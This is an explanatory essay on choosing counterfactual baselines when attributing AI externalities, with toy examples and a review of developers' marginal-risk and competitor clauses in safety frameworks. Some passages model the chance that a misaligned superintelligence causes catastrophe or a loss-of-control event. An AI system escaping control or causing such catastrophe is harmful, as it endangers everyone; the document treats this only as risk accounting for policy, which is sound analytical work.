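# Counterfactual baselines for attributing externalities to a deployed AI system

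## What a baseline is and how it can reverse a verdict

An AI system can serve its users well and still harm people who never chose to use it. Economists call such a side effect an externality. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses pollution as the main example. A polluter considers only its own costs and profits while other people bear the illness and lost tourism, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for that harm too. Externalities can also be good, as when one firm's research adds to what other firms know. The economist George Stigler defined an externality as an effect, beneficial or harmful, on someone "who was not a party to the decision". *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?*, an article from the American Institute for Economic Research, adopts his definition and notes that almost any economics textbook has a similar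 one.

Working out how much harm one particular system caused is harder than establishing that harm occurred. An analyst has to compare the actual world with a baseline, which is a world nobody can observe, where the system is missing, its operator took more care, or the whole technology never arrived. Two analysts can agree on every observed fact about a deployment and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm, because they have used different baselines. *Defining the baseline* (Griffiths and Dockins, 2018) says that the baseline fundamentally determines the result of a cost-benefit analysis, yet textbooks and journal articles often give it limited attention.

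### Externalities and verdicts

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives an early list of externalities from AI. A biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment is more likely to hurt the accused than the buyer of the tool. Automation may displace people who receive none of the profits. Wider use of AI may also erode trust in online sources, a harm so diffuse that it would be hard to hold any one company liable. AI agents can cause further externalities because they act as well as answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that places forty orders before anyone looks. The orders change the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the product is safety-critical, the risk that workers face. None of these people took part in the decision to let the agent buy things.

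Both lists mix two kinds of effect that economists distinguish. AIER explains the difference with an example about two cars. If Sarah negligently damages Silas's car, she owes him for the damage. If she instead puts her own car up for sale, and the extra supply lowers the price Silas can get for his by $1,000, he may be just as badly off, but she owes him nothing. This second effect is a pecuniary externality. It reaches Silas only through market prices, and whoever buys his car gains roughly what he loses. The rival's lost revenue and much of the displaced worker's lost wage are also pecuniary. The losses of the injured worker and the wrongly detained defendant are not, because nobody gains what they lose.

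Analysts often leave pecuniary effects out of the total because they expect them to cancel. This is a reasonable default, but it depends on markets being free of distortions such as taxes, monopoly or unpriced pollution. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) accepts the argument for undistorted markets but adds that every market is distorted to some degree. Even when the effects cancel in the total, they can matter a good deal for who gains and who loses.

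A verdict on a deployment calls it net beneficial if its benefit exceeds its harm, and net harmful if it doesn't. Some verdicts instead pass any system whose added harm stays under a limit. Either way, somebody has to decide whose gains and losses count, which EPA calls standing. The most inclusive choice is to count everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live, though regulators often count only people within the national border. EPA insists that any group whose costs are counted must also have its benefits counted. The rest is a policy choice, which can change. For guidance on when to count people abroad, EPA points to the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the rulebook of the White House budget office. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded that edition in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 text.

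### The comparison world

The harm that an analyst charges to a system is a subtraction:

$$\text{harm charged to a system} = \text{third-party harm in the actual world} - \text{third-party harm in the comparison world}$$

The benefit credited to the system has the same form, with user benefit in place of third-party harm. This formula is closely related to what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalizes that account for an AI's decisions, which requires a baseline decision. It defines the harm of a decision as the expected gain in utility had the AI taken a different, default decision. The definition works for any default, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

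Regulators have long experience of supplying baselines. The EPA defines the baseline as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". Because the world would change even without the regulation, comparing outcomes with and without it is different from comparing outcomes before and after it. In a hypothetical town, there are 100 phone scams in the year before a voice-cloning app appears and 130 in the year after. A before-and-after comparison attributes 30 scams to the app. But if scams were already rising and would have reached 120 anyway, the app caused 10, whereas if they were falling and would have dropped to 90, it caused 40.

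EPA also wants the baseline to be a likely course of events. But its analysts commonly assume that every firm fully complies with existing rules, even where some firms don't. So a baseline may describe either what would have happened or what would have happened if people had obeyed the law. Where analysts cannot settle on one reasonable baseline, EPA allows several, but warns that each comparison must be internally consistent.

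In AI safety policy, the same choice arises in assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines: what humans can do on the task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it gave extra weight to harm beyond what existing technology allows. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) therefore compares gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with human experts where scores for them exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of greater openness relative to a baseline. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk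 Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against such baselines.

### Three apps in one town

An invented example shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of baseline. Three similar image-editing apps serve a small town. Residents enjoy them, but a few also use them to make humiliating fakes of neighbours, who use none of the apps and never agreed to this. The table puts user benefit and third-party harm on the same scale.

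| Apps running | User benefit | Third-party harm | Balance | Change made by the latest app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | −20 | +40 benefit, +60 harm: −20 |
| 2 | 52 | 75 | −23 | +12 benefit, +15 harm: −3 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | −20 | +8 benefit, +5 harm: +3 |

Both columns flatten out because a person needs only one app, whether to edit a holiday photo or to make a fake. Further apps bring some new features and some new victims, but they mostly move existing users and misusers from one app to another.

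If one of the town's three apps closes while the other two keep running, users lose 8 and the neighbours are spared 5. Compared with that baseline, the app has a net benefit of 3, so it passes. The apps are alike, so an auditor who examined them one by one would clear all three. Yet together they leave the town 20 worse off than it would be with no apps. The auditor would attribute only 15 of the neighbours' 80 units of harm to the individual apps, leaving 65 unattributed.

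The same kind of arithmetic applies beyond apps. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous work. A commenter replied with a toy calculation in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then. The outcome depends on whichever developer builds it first. The commenter puts the chance of catastrophe at 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. On the same assumptions, the first developer alone brings the chance to 72%. The inputs are made up and the calculation counts only harm, but a developer in that world could truthfully say that its own departure would hardly reduce the risk.

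Small increases in risk can add up to a large total over time. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, and each developer uses the last one as the baseline, every increase looks small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this where developers compare a new model with the riskiest models already available, instead of with a world that has only the technology of about 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and says that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk.

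The most common error with baselines is to use two of them in one sum. The operator of the third app might say, "My app is worth 40 to its users, and since my rivals would have caused nearly all the harm anyway, I have added only 5." That gives +35. The operator can defend each number, but no single comparison yields both, because 40 is the benefit of one app in a town with no others and 5 is the harm of one app in a town with two others. With two rivals running, much of the benefit would also have occurred anyway, and the third app adds only 8. If all three operators reasoned this way, they would claim a combined +105 for a town that stands at −20. A hostile critic can make the opposite mistake by subtracting the large harm from the small benefit, which gives 8 − 60 = −52. In a footnote to its guidelines, EPA tells analysts who use several baselines not to combine results from different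 ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often AI developers make this error. Williams and colleagues describe the framework that Meta published in February 2025, under which a model counts as "critical" only if a given threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. For models below that level, Meta also considers potential benefits when it decides how to release them. The test for harm therefore uses a baseline that includes rival models and tools. If Meta measured benefits against a baseline without them, it would repeat the error that produced the +35. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies even the test for harm, and their account doesn't specify what Meta compares the benefits with.

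### What a baseline cannot change

This does not mean that any verdict can be justified. Suppose a town council can close all the apps or keep one, two or three of them. The next table shows how these four options score against three baselines.

| Baseline | Close all | Keep one | Keep two | Keep all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 0 | −20 | −23 | −20 |
| Two apps | +23 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Three apps | +20 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

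The score for keeping all three apps is negative, positive or zero, depending on the row. But closing them all comes out best in every row, keeping two comes out worst, and the other two options tie. This is no accident of the numbers. To change the baseline is to subtract a different constant from every option, and the gap between any two options stays the same:

$$(V_a - c) - (V_b - c) = V_a - V_b$$

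Here $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the balances of two options and $c$ is the balance of the baseline. This leads to EPA's rule for ranking options, which is to use one baseline for all of them. An analyst who does so and only wants to know which option is best can pick nearly any baseline and get the same answer.

The guarantee holds for differences between totals but fails for some other measures. A ratio of benefit to harm can rank options differently under different baselines, and so can a measure that counts only harm, person by person. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm as the utility lost in cases where a default action would have turned out better, with no credit for cases where it would have turned out worse. Its example compares two medical treatments with the same average effect. One never kills a patient who would have recovered untreated, and the other does so with probability 0.1.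 Under this measure, the default determines which cases enter the sum, so changing it does more than shift every score by a constant.

A common baseline doesn't change the ranking of options, but it can still reverse a verdict. The simplest cause is a rule that depends on a score's sign or on whether the score crosses a threshold. For example, the rule "approve any deployment with a positive balance" approves all three apps against a baseline of two apps but rejects them against a baseline of none. The rule "choose the best option available" doesn't have this problem. Mismatched baselines can also reverse a verdict, as with the +35 above, which measures benefits against one baseline and harms against another.

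The deepest disagreements arise when people evaluate different decision-makers' options. The operator of one app can stay or leave. Staying gives the town −20 and leaving gives it −23, so staying is better by 3, whichever baseline is used. The council can close everything, which is better by 20. Neither is mistaken, because they have different options. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found such a reversal among student users of TikTok and Instagram, who on average valued their own accounts but would have paid for the platform to go away for everyone.

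If the council can add or remove only one app at a time, and does so whenever the change improves the balance, the outcome depends on where it starts. Starting from no apps, it rejects the first applicant, because one app makes the town worse off by 20, and it stays at none. Starting from three, it keeps all three, because removing any one makes the town worse off by 3. EPA guidelines address a similar problem, in which several linked rules affect an industry at once. They tell analysts to compare the whole package with a world that has none of the rules, and also to examine each distinct provision, because a package can be beneficial overall and still contain a harmful provision. For the three apps, the comparison with none is the one that reveals the problem, because each app looks beneficial when the other two are already there, but together they leave the town worse off.

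### Four purposes and five positions

The right comparison depends partly on how the answer will be used. People who ask how much harm a system is responsible for may have any of four uses in mind.

One use of a baseline is to decide whether to release, withdraw or restrict a system. Whoever is deciding needs to know what would change, given how everyone else will respond. In the town, that change is 8 units of benefit and 5 of harm for a single operator's decision, and 60 units of benefit and 80 of harm for the council's.

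Blame is a separate question, and the town's table doesn't bear on it directly because it doesn't record what the operators knew or could have done. An operator may deserve blame for ignoring a cheap filter against fakes, even if a rival would have produced every one of them. If the operator took every reasonable precaution, it may deserve no blame, however large the harm.

Compensation payments have to add up to the loss. If each app pays only for the harm its own removal would prevent, the neighbours recover 15 of the 80 they lost. If each pays for the harm it would cause as the only app in town, they collect 180. Compensation differs from the tax that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed, which Helbling describes as a charge on polluters equal to the harm they cause others. That tax is meant to influence the polluter's decision, and it can do so even if the victims receive none of the money.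 Both instruments depend on a record of who did what, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats as the precondition for any liability rule to work.

The last job is keeping public accounts, where many organisations report figures that others will add up and track over the years. This practice is most developed in climate reporting. Resources' *Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards?* lists the official reasons for companies to report the emissions from their purchased electricity, including setting reduction targets, tracking performance and informing the public. These accounts assign each company a portion of existing emissions. Estimating what would change if the company acted differently requires a separate method. Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you have never heard of*, calls the two methods attributional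 and consequential, and argues that environmental professionals and standard-setters too often confuse them and make bad decisions as a result. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting summarized* (2025) uses "allocational" in place of "attributional".

The purposes do not settle everything, because people who share a purpose still disagree about the baseline. Five positions are in play:

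1. Charge a system only with the harm that would disappear if it alone shut down and its rivals kept running.
2. Compare the actual world with one that has no systems of that kind at all.
3. Hold each contributor answerable for the harm that the group does together, even if its own departure would change little or nothing.
4. Divide the joint harm into shares that add up to the total, for example by the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.
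5. Compare what the operator did with what it should have done, so that a standard of proper conduct fills the place of the default action in *Counterfactual harm*.

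## Counting only what one system adds while its rivals keep running

The first of the five positions usually places the lightest burden on an operator. It attributes to a system only its marginal contribution, the harm that would disappear if that system alone shut down. For the third app in the town, this is 5 units.

The argument for this baseline starts from the operator's choice between keeping the app running and closing it. If she closes it, the neighbours still suffer 75 of their 80 units of harm. Attributing all 80 to her would favour closing the app, which would take 8 units of benefit from her users to spare the neighbours 5 units of harm. An operator who acts on marginal contributions avoids such losses, provided everyone else carries on as before, because she changes course only when doing so improves the total.

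Withdrawing a system can even increase harm. Suppose the third app has better filters than its rivals, so people who misuse it make milder fakes than they would if it closed and they switched to a rival. The app's marginal contribution to harm could then be negative even though people misuse it every day. An auditor who only counted the fakes made with it would miss this.

### Harm and marginal cost

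The counterfactual comparative account of harm is the philosophers' general version of this idea. On that account, the size of a harm is how much better off the person would have been without the act:

$$\text{harm of act } a \text{ to person } s = w_s(\text{without } a) - w_s(\text{with } a)$$

$w_s$ is how well the person's life goes. The account explains harms that a before-and-after comparison misses. If someone cheats an heir out of a legacy she never knew about, she is no poorer than before, but she is poorer than she would have been. The account also explains how death can harm a person who feels nothing afterwards, since death deprives her of the life she would have had.

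The definition doesn't mention rivals, but they matter because philosophers commonly take "without the act" to mean the nearest possible world, the one that differs from ours only as much as removing the act requires. If the rival apps would have stayed open, they stay open in the comparison. The marginal contribution is then the sum, over all third parties, of the effects this account attributes to one operator's decision. The total doesn't show who was harmed. For example, if closing the third app would only have led a harasser to pick on a different neighbour, the town's total is the same either way, but on this account the app still harmed the neighbour he did pick on.

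Economists reason in the same way about marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Imagine a water company whose pipes cost $1 million a year however many homes connect, plus $10 a year to pump water to each home. With 10,000 homes, the average cost is $110. A household deciding whether to connect should pay $10 a year, because that is all its connection adds to the company's costs. But if every household pays $10, the company collects only $100,000 towards a bill of $1.1 million. The town's neighbours face the same shortfall when each app is held responsible only for its marginal contribution, because in both cases the early units add more to the total than the later ones.

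The marginal position is lenient only where systems can replace one another. When each additional system adds more harm than the last, the charges add up to more than the total harm. Suppose two AI models are harmless separately, but a criminal who combines them can do 10 units of harm. Removing either model prevents all 10, so each has a marginal contribution of 10 and the two charges add up to 20. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI think such combinations are realistic, because models with different strengths can help a bad actor more together than either can alone.

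### From open models to competitor clauses

Marginal risk became part of AI policy through the debate over open-weight models. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed measuring how much risk such models add to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if a search engine finds the same facts. Under their framework, an analyst identifies a threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, and only then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. They found the research available at the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

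A search engine is a fairly stable baseline, but a competitor's model is less so because the competitor may take your model into account when deciding how careful to be. Yet by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table follows Williams and colleagues' account of those frameworks.

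| Company and date | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer that passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's system with "high" or "critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar capability with weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
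| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | A model is "critical" only if it "uniquely enables" a catastrophic threat scenario |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | It considers the extra capability in its overall assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools such as internet search | Its thresholds concern "material uplift" beyond these |

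Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began in 2023 with a much narrower exception. It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and to press the US government to act.

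OpenAI attached more conditions. It has to confirm rigorously that the other developer has taken the step, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, which limits how far one adjustment can go. But each time a careless rival cuts its safeguards, the minimum OpenAI must maintain also falls.

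In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still said that some measures had little social value unless the whole field applied them.

Other industries do use relative standards. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The competitor clauses, by contrast, let an existing company become more dangerous because a newcomer is. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is in research on viruses, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk. Unlike frontier AI developers, though, those laboratories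 work under strict oversight.

According to the same authors, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to secure a model against theft. It is less clear whether they may make a similar comparison when deciding how to stop a model from behaving dangerously.

Anyone who relies on a competitor clause also has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good its safeguards are, and how lowering their own safeguards would change total risk. Developers have trouble judging capability even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Public claims about a rival's model may exaggerate its abilities, and companies often keep their safeguards secret.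 A company that overrates its rival's model or underrates its rival's safeguards will overestimate how much it can relax its own safeguards.

### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic has since given the comparison with rivals a much larger role. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That standard was absolute, and the competitor clause was an exception to it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

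Anthropic's stated reason was a collective-action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

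Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were lax. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger ones if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards it already had. The reversal probably matters most when a company knows little about its rivals, since that uncertainty gave it no ground for lowering its standards under the old policy and gives it no duty to raise them under the new one.

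The competitor commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, closely follow the logic of counting only a company's marginal contribution to harm. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them, again with delays if necessary. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic doesn't promise a delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing. This fits the marginal logic because Anthropic may add very little harm when careless rivals are close, whereas without rivals it would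 add all of it.

The policy also makes the argument harder to use. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and partly justifies going ahead by its own small marginal share, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what good its continued work does, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy is enough. For one threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a fixed comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that a rival's newer release cannot shrink the measured capability.

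These commitments may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. On 30 November, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the blog post announcing this wait, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days.

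A company that accepts the collective-action argument can still slow down by itself. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Critics object that freedom to pause is weaker than a promise. One of them, Nathan Calvin, charges that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop, in a list relayed by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change by someone involved in it, says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

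### When any of several causes would have been enough

The main objection to the marginal position is that it can attribute a serious harm to no one. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines in turn. None of them protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Without any one of the mines, he would still have had four exposures and been just as ill, so on the counterfactual comparative account no mine harmed him. Four of the five would have had to protect him to prevent the cancer. This is called overdetermination, where more causes are present than are needed to produce the harm.

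Preemption also leads to this result. Suppose a harasser in the town makes a fake with the first app at noon. Had that app been down, he would have made the same fake with the second app an hour later. Only the first app played any part in the harm, but removing it would have delayed the harm by at most an hour. Much of the misuse that moves between AI systems has this form, because a person who wants one fake usually needs only one app. Unlike the five mines, the apps leave a record of which one produced the harm, but that record doesn't count under the marginal position.

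Meta's "uniquely enabling" test has this weakness. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and a terrorist would succeed with either. The attack then doesn't depend on "this particular model" for either one. Taken literally, the test would classify neither model as critical, although it would classify each as critical if the other didn't exist.

Overdetermination matters more when each cause is more likely to be sufficient on its own. Williams and colleagues observe that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second might double that chance. If the risks are independent, the total is 1.99%, so the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would add alone. As the individual risks grow, counting only added risk excuses a larger share of the second model's risk, which is an awkward property for a safety standard.

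The LessWrong commenter's calculation about three developers shows the other extreme. With $n$ developers, each 80% likely to build a deadly superintelligence, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.2^n$, and the chance that the winner's system is misaligned is 0.9, so

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^n)$$

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
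|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer makes a difference only if both others fail, which has a 4% chance, and it then builds a misaligned system, which has a 72% chance. Multiplying the two gives the 2.88 points. Any of the three developers can be counted as the third, so their marginal contributions total 8.64 points, and more than 80 of the 89.28 points are attributed to no developer. If the developers use similar technology, their chances of success are not fully independent, and the marginal figures fall further. If they always succeed or fail together, the second and third add nothing.

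A small change to the example makes the strongest case for Anthropic's argument. If the third developer is more careful, with a 50% chance of alignment, and is as likely as each of the others to arrive first, the chance of catastrophe with all three is about 76%, compared with 86.4% if it leaves the race to the other two. Its marginal contribution is therefore about −10 percentage points, even though it would create a 40% chance of catastrophe if it were the only developer. Any developer with more than about a 19% chance of alignment lowers the risk by taking part, although one just above that threshold is still far more likely than not to kill everyone if it wins.

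That result assumes that the other two behave the same way whether the careful developer stays or leaves. If its public exit alarmed them enough to raise their own chances of alignment from 10% to 21%, leaving would be slightly better than staying. Williams and Freund think something like this was possible under Anthropic's old policy, since a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously and might have spurred others to act. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused. The disagreement about Anthropic's argument is therefore more about how rivals and governments would respond, which the invented percentages cannot settle, than about whether to count marginal contributions.

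### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of the marginal position can point out that people act before they know whether their act will be decisive, so a cause that turns out to be redundant may still have been a grave risk in expectation. When a mine owner hires the worker, she doesn't know where else he will work. If there is a one-in-four chance that he will be exposed exactly once elsewhere, there is a one-in-four chance that her masks will save his life, which is an excellent reason to provide them. Likewise, 2.88 percentage points amounts to about 230 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, even though it looks small beside 89.28.

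This reply works for decisions about releasing, withdrawing or restricting a system. It gives the operator the quantity she needs, provided she includes how rivals and regulators would react. But it still doesn't account for the total harm. With ten developers in the same example, each one's marginal contribution falls to about 3,000 expected deaths, while the chance of catastrophe stays close to 90%. The marginal figure is right for someone deciding for one developer, but wrong for a government that can stop all ten.

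A second defence keeps the counterfactual test but applies it to several acts together. The philosopher Neil Feit holds a view of this kind, on which several events can jointly harm someone even though none of them does so alone. The five mines together made the worker worse off, and the three apps together made their neighbours worse off. The group needs some limit, because the five mines plus a local bakery would also pass the test. A natural limit is to count a group only if removing all its members would prevent the harm and leaving any one of them in place would not. For the worker, the groups that qualify are the sets of four mines, so every mine belongs to some of them and the bakery belongs to none.

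For compensation, this is the only reply that covers the full loss. Expected effects don't help a worker whose five exposures are already on record, because the chance that any one mine was decisive is now zero. Treating the mines as a group at least establishes that together they owe him something. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold each mine liable, even though precautions at any single one would not have saved him. But the test doesn't determine how to divide the compensation among the mines, and it handles preemption badly. Nobody would have made the noon fake if both apps had been missing, so the test places the second app in the group that did the harm, even though it did nothing but exist.

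The bluntest defence is to accept that if no single operator could have spared the neighbours most of their 80 units, no single operator is answerable for them, and the remedy is up to the council. This is consistent, and it is often good advice about where to direct political effort. But as Williams and Freund observe of Anthropic, a company that blames a collective-action problem should be pushing hard for regulation, and they thought Anthropic's efforts lagged behind its own argument. The defence also gives every company a reason to report that its own addition is small. Williams and Freund warned that the old escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to say so even when it was false. Under the new policy, approval by the board and the trust may restrain that temptation, but Anthropic would still benefit from finding a small number.

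Accepting that one party adds no harm when others would have caused it anyway gives the wrong answer about blame. The mine owner who didn't provide masks did something wrong even if four others did the same. Judging her by the expected effects of her choice works better, because she is then at fault for risking the worker's life, whatever the other mines turned out to have done. But her fault still shrinks as more negligent mines open, which is hard to believe. Derek Parfit's proposal to judge acts as members of a set starts from this difficulty. A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival did may also weaken its own defence. Williams and colleagues argue that once it has recognised the risk and guarded against it, it can hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

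Public accounts need a figure for the whole group, which again only the joint comparison supplies. The separate marginal figures add up to 15 units of harm in a town that suffered 80, so a reader who relied on their sum would think the problem largely solved. They can still be useful beside the total. Anthropic makes a similar commitment in its risk reports, where it says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

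## Comparing with a world without the technology

The second position addresses the harm that marginal contributions leave out. An analyst who compares the town with one that has no such apps counts all 80 units of the neighbours' harm.

In AI safety, the world without the technology is usually defined by a date. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a "pre-AI" baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. Their "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already pointed out that a company that includes current AI systems in its baseline must also say whether it counts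 its own systems or only those of its competitors. If it counts its own, each version of its product raises the baseline risk, so the next version appears to add less.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, draws a similar contrast in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers using a static historical standard set a risk threshold once and never adjust it. In a marginal assessment, they ask what a model adds to whatever is already possible, so their reference point moves with every release.

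### The world of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) measured the risk of misuse against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. A footnote allowed this baseline to change if biological or cyber defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, so a model might later need fewer safeguards. But other companies' language models didn't count as a source of such information. Anthropic wrote that the fact that those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

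The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead suggests a world with the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The first baseline removes all advanced AI and lets the rest of the world develop, while the second keeps the AI of 2023. The difference may be small for weapons, because Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to pose significant risks of catastrophe. It could be large for the town's fakes, because people could already make fakes with the image generators of 2023, and an analyst who keeps those generators in the comparison world does not count that harm.

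### How small steps add up

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that the harms from successive releases accumulate. Suppose that with the technology of 2023 the world would suffer 100 serious cyberattacks a year. Ten firms then release one model each per month, and every release raises the expected number of attacks by one a year. A regulator compares each release with the technology already available and permits it if it adds no more than one attack a year.

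The first release raises the expected number of attacks a year from 100 to 101 and passes. The regulator compares the second release with a world that already contains the first, finds a rise from 101 to 102, and passes it too. After a month the number is 110. After a year the firms have made 120 releases. Each passed with a measured increase of no more than one, but the expected number of attacks has risen to 220 a year.

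The sum of the comparisons is

$$(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_n - R_{n-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

where $R_0$ is the expected harm with the technology of 2023 and $R_k$ is the expected harm after release number $k$. The regulator looks at one bracket at a time. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the comparison with 2023. So these increments do add up to the total, unlike the marginal contributions of the three apps, because the regulator measures each one at the moment of release and not with all the later models already in place. Anyone who kept the results of all 120 tests could recover the 120 extra attacks.

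Williams and colleagues warn that a gradual rise is especially likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors the total. They call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep".

Even a diligent record-keeper who adds up every firm's reported increase could miss the total increase if the tests are coarse. Suppose each of 120 firms adds one attack a year, but no test can detect an increase of fewer than two. Every firm then honestly reports no measurable increase, and the reports add up to zero. An analyst who used the same test to compare the latest situation directly with 2023 would easily detect the rise of 120. A fixed baseline can therefore reveal an increase that the sum of the reports misses, because a large gap is easier to measure than a small one.

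A stricter limit on each release doesn't slow the total if firms respond by releasing smaller updates more often:

| Increase allowed per release | Releases per firm per month | Total increase after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 120 |

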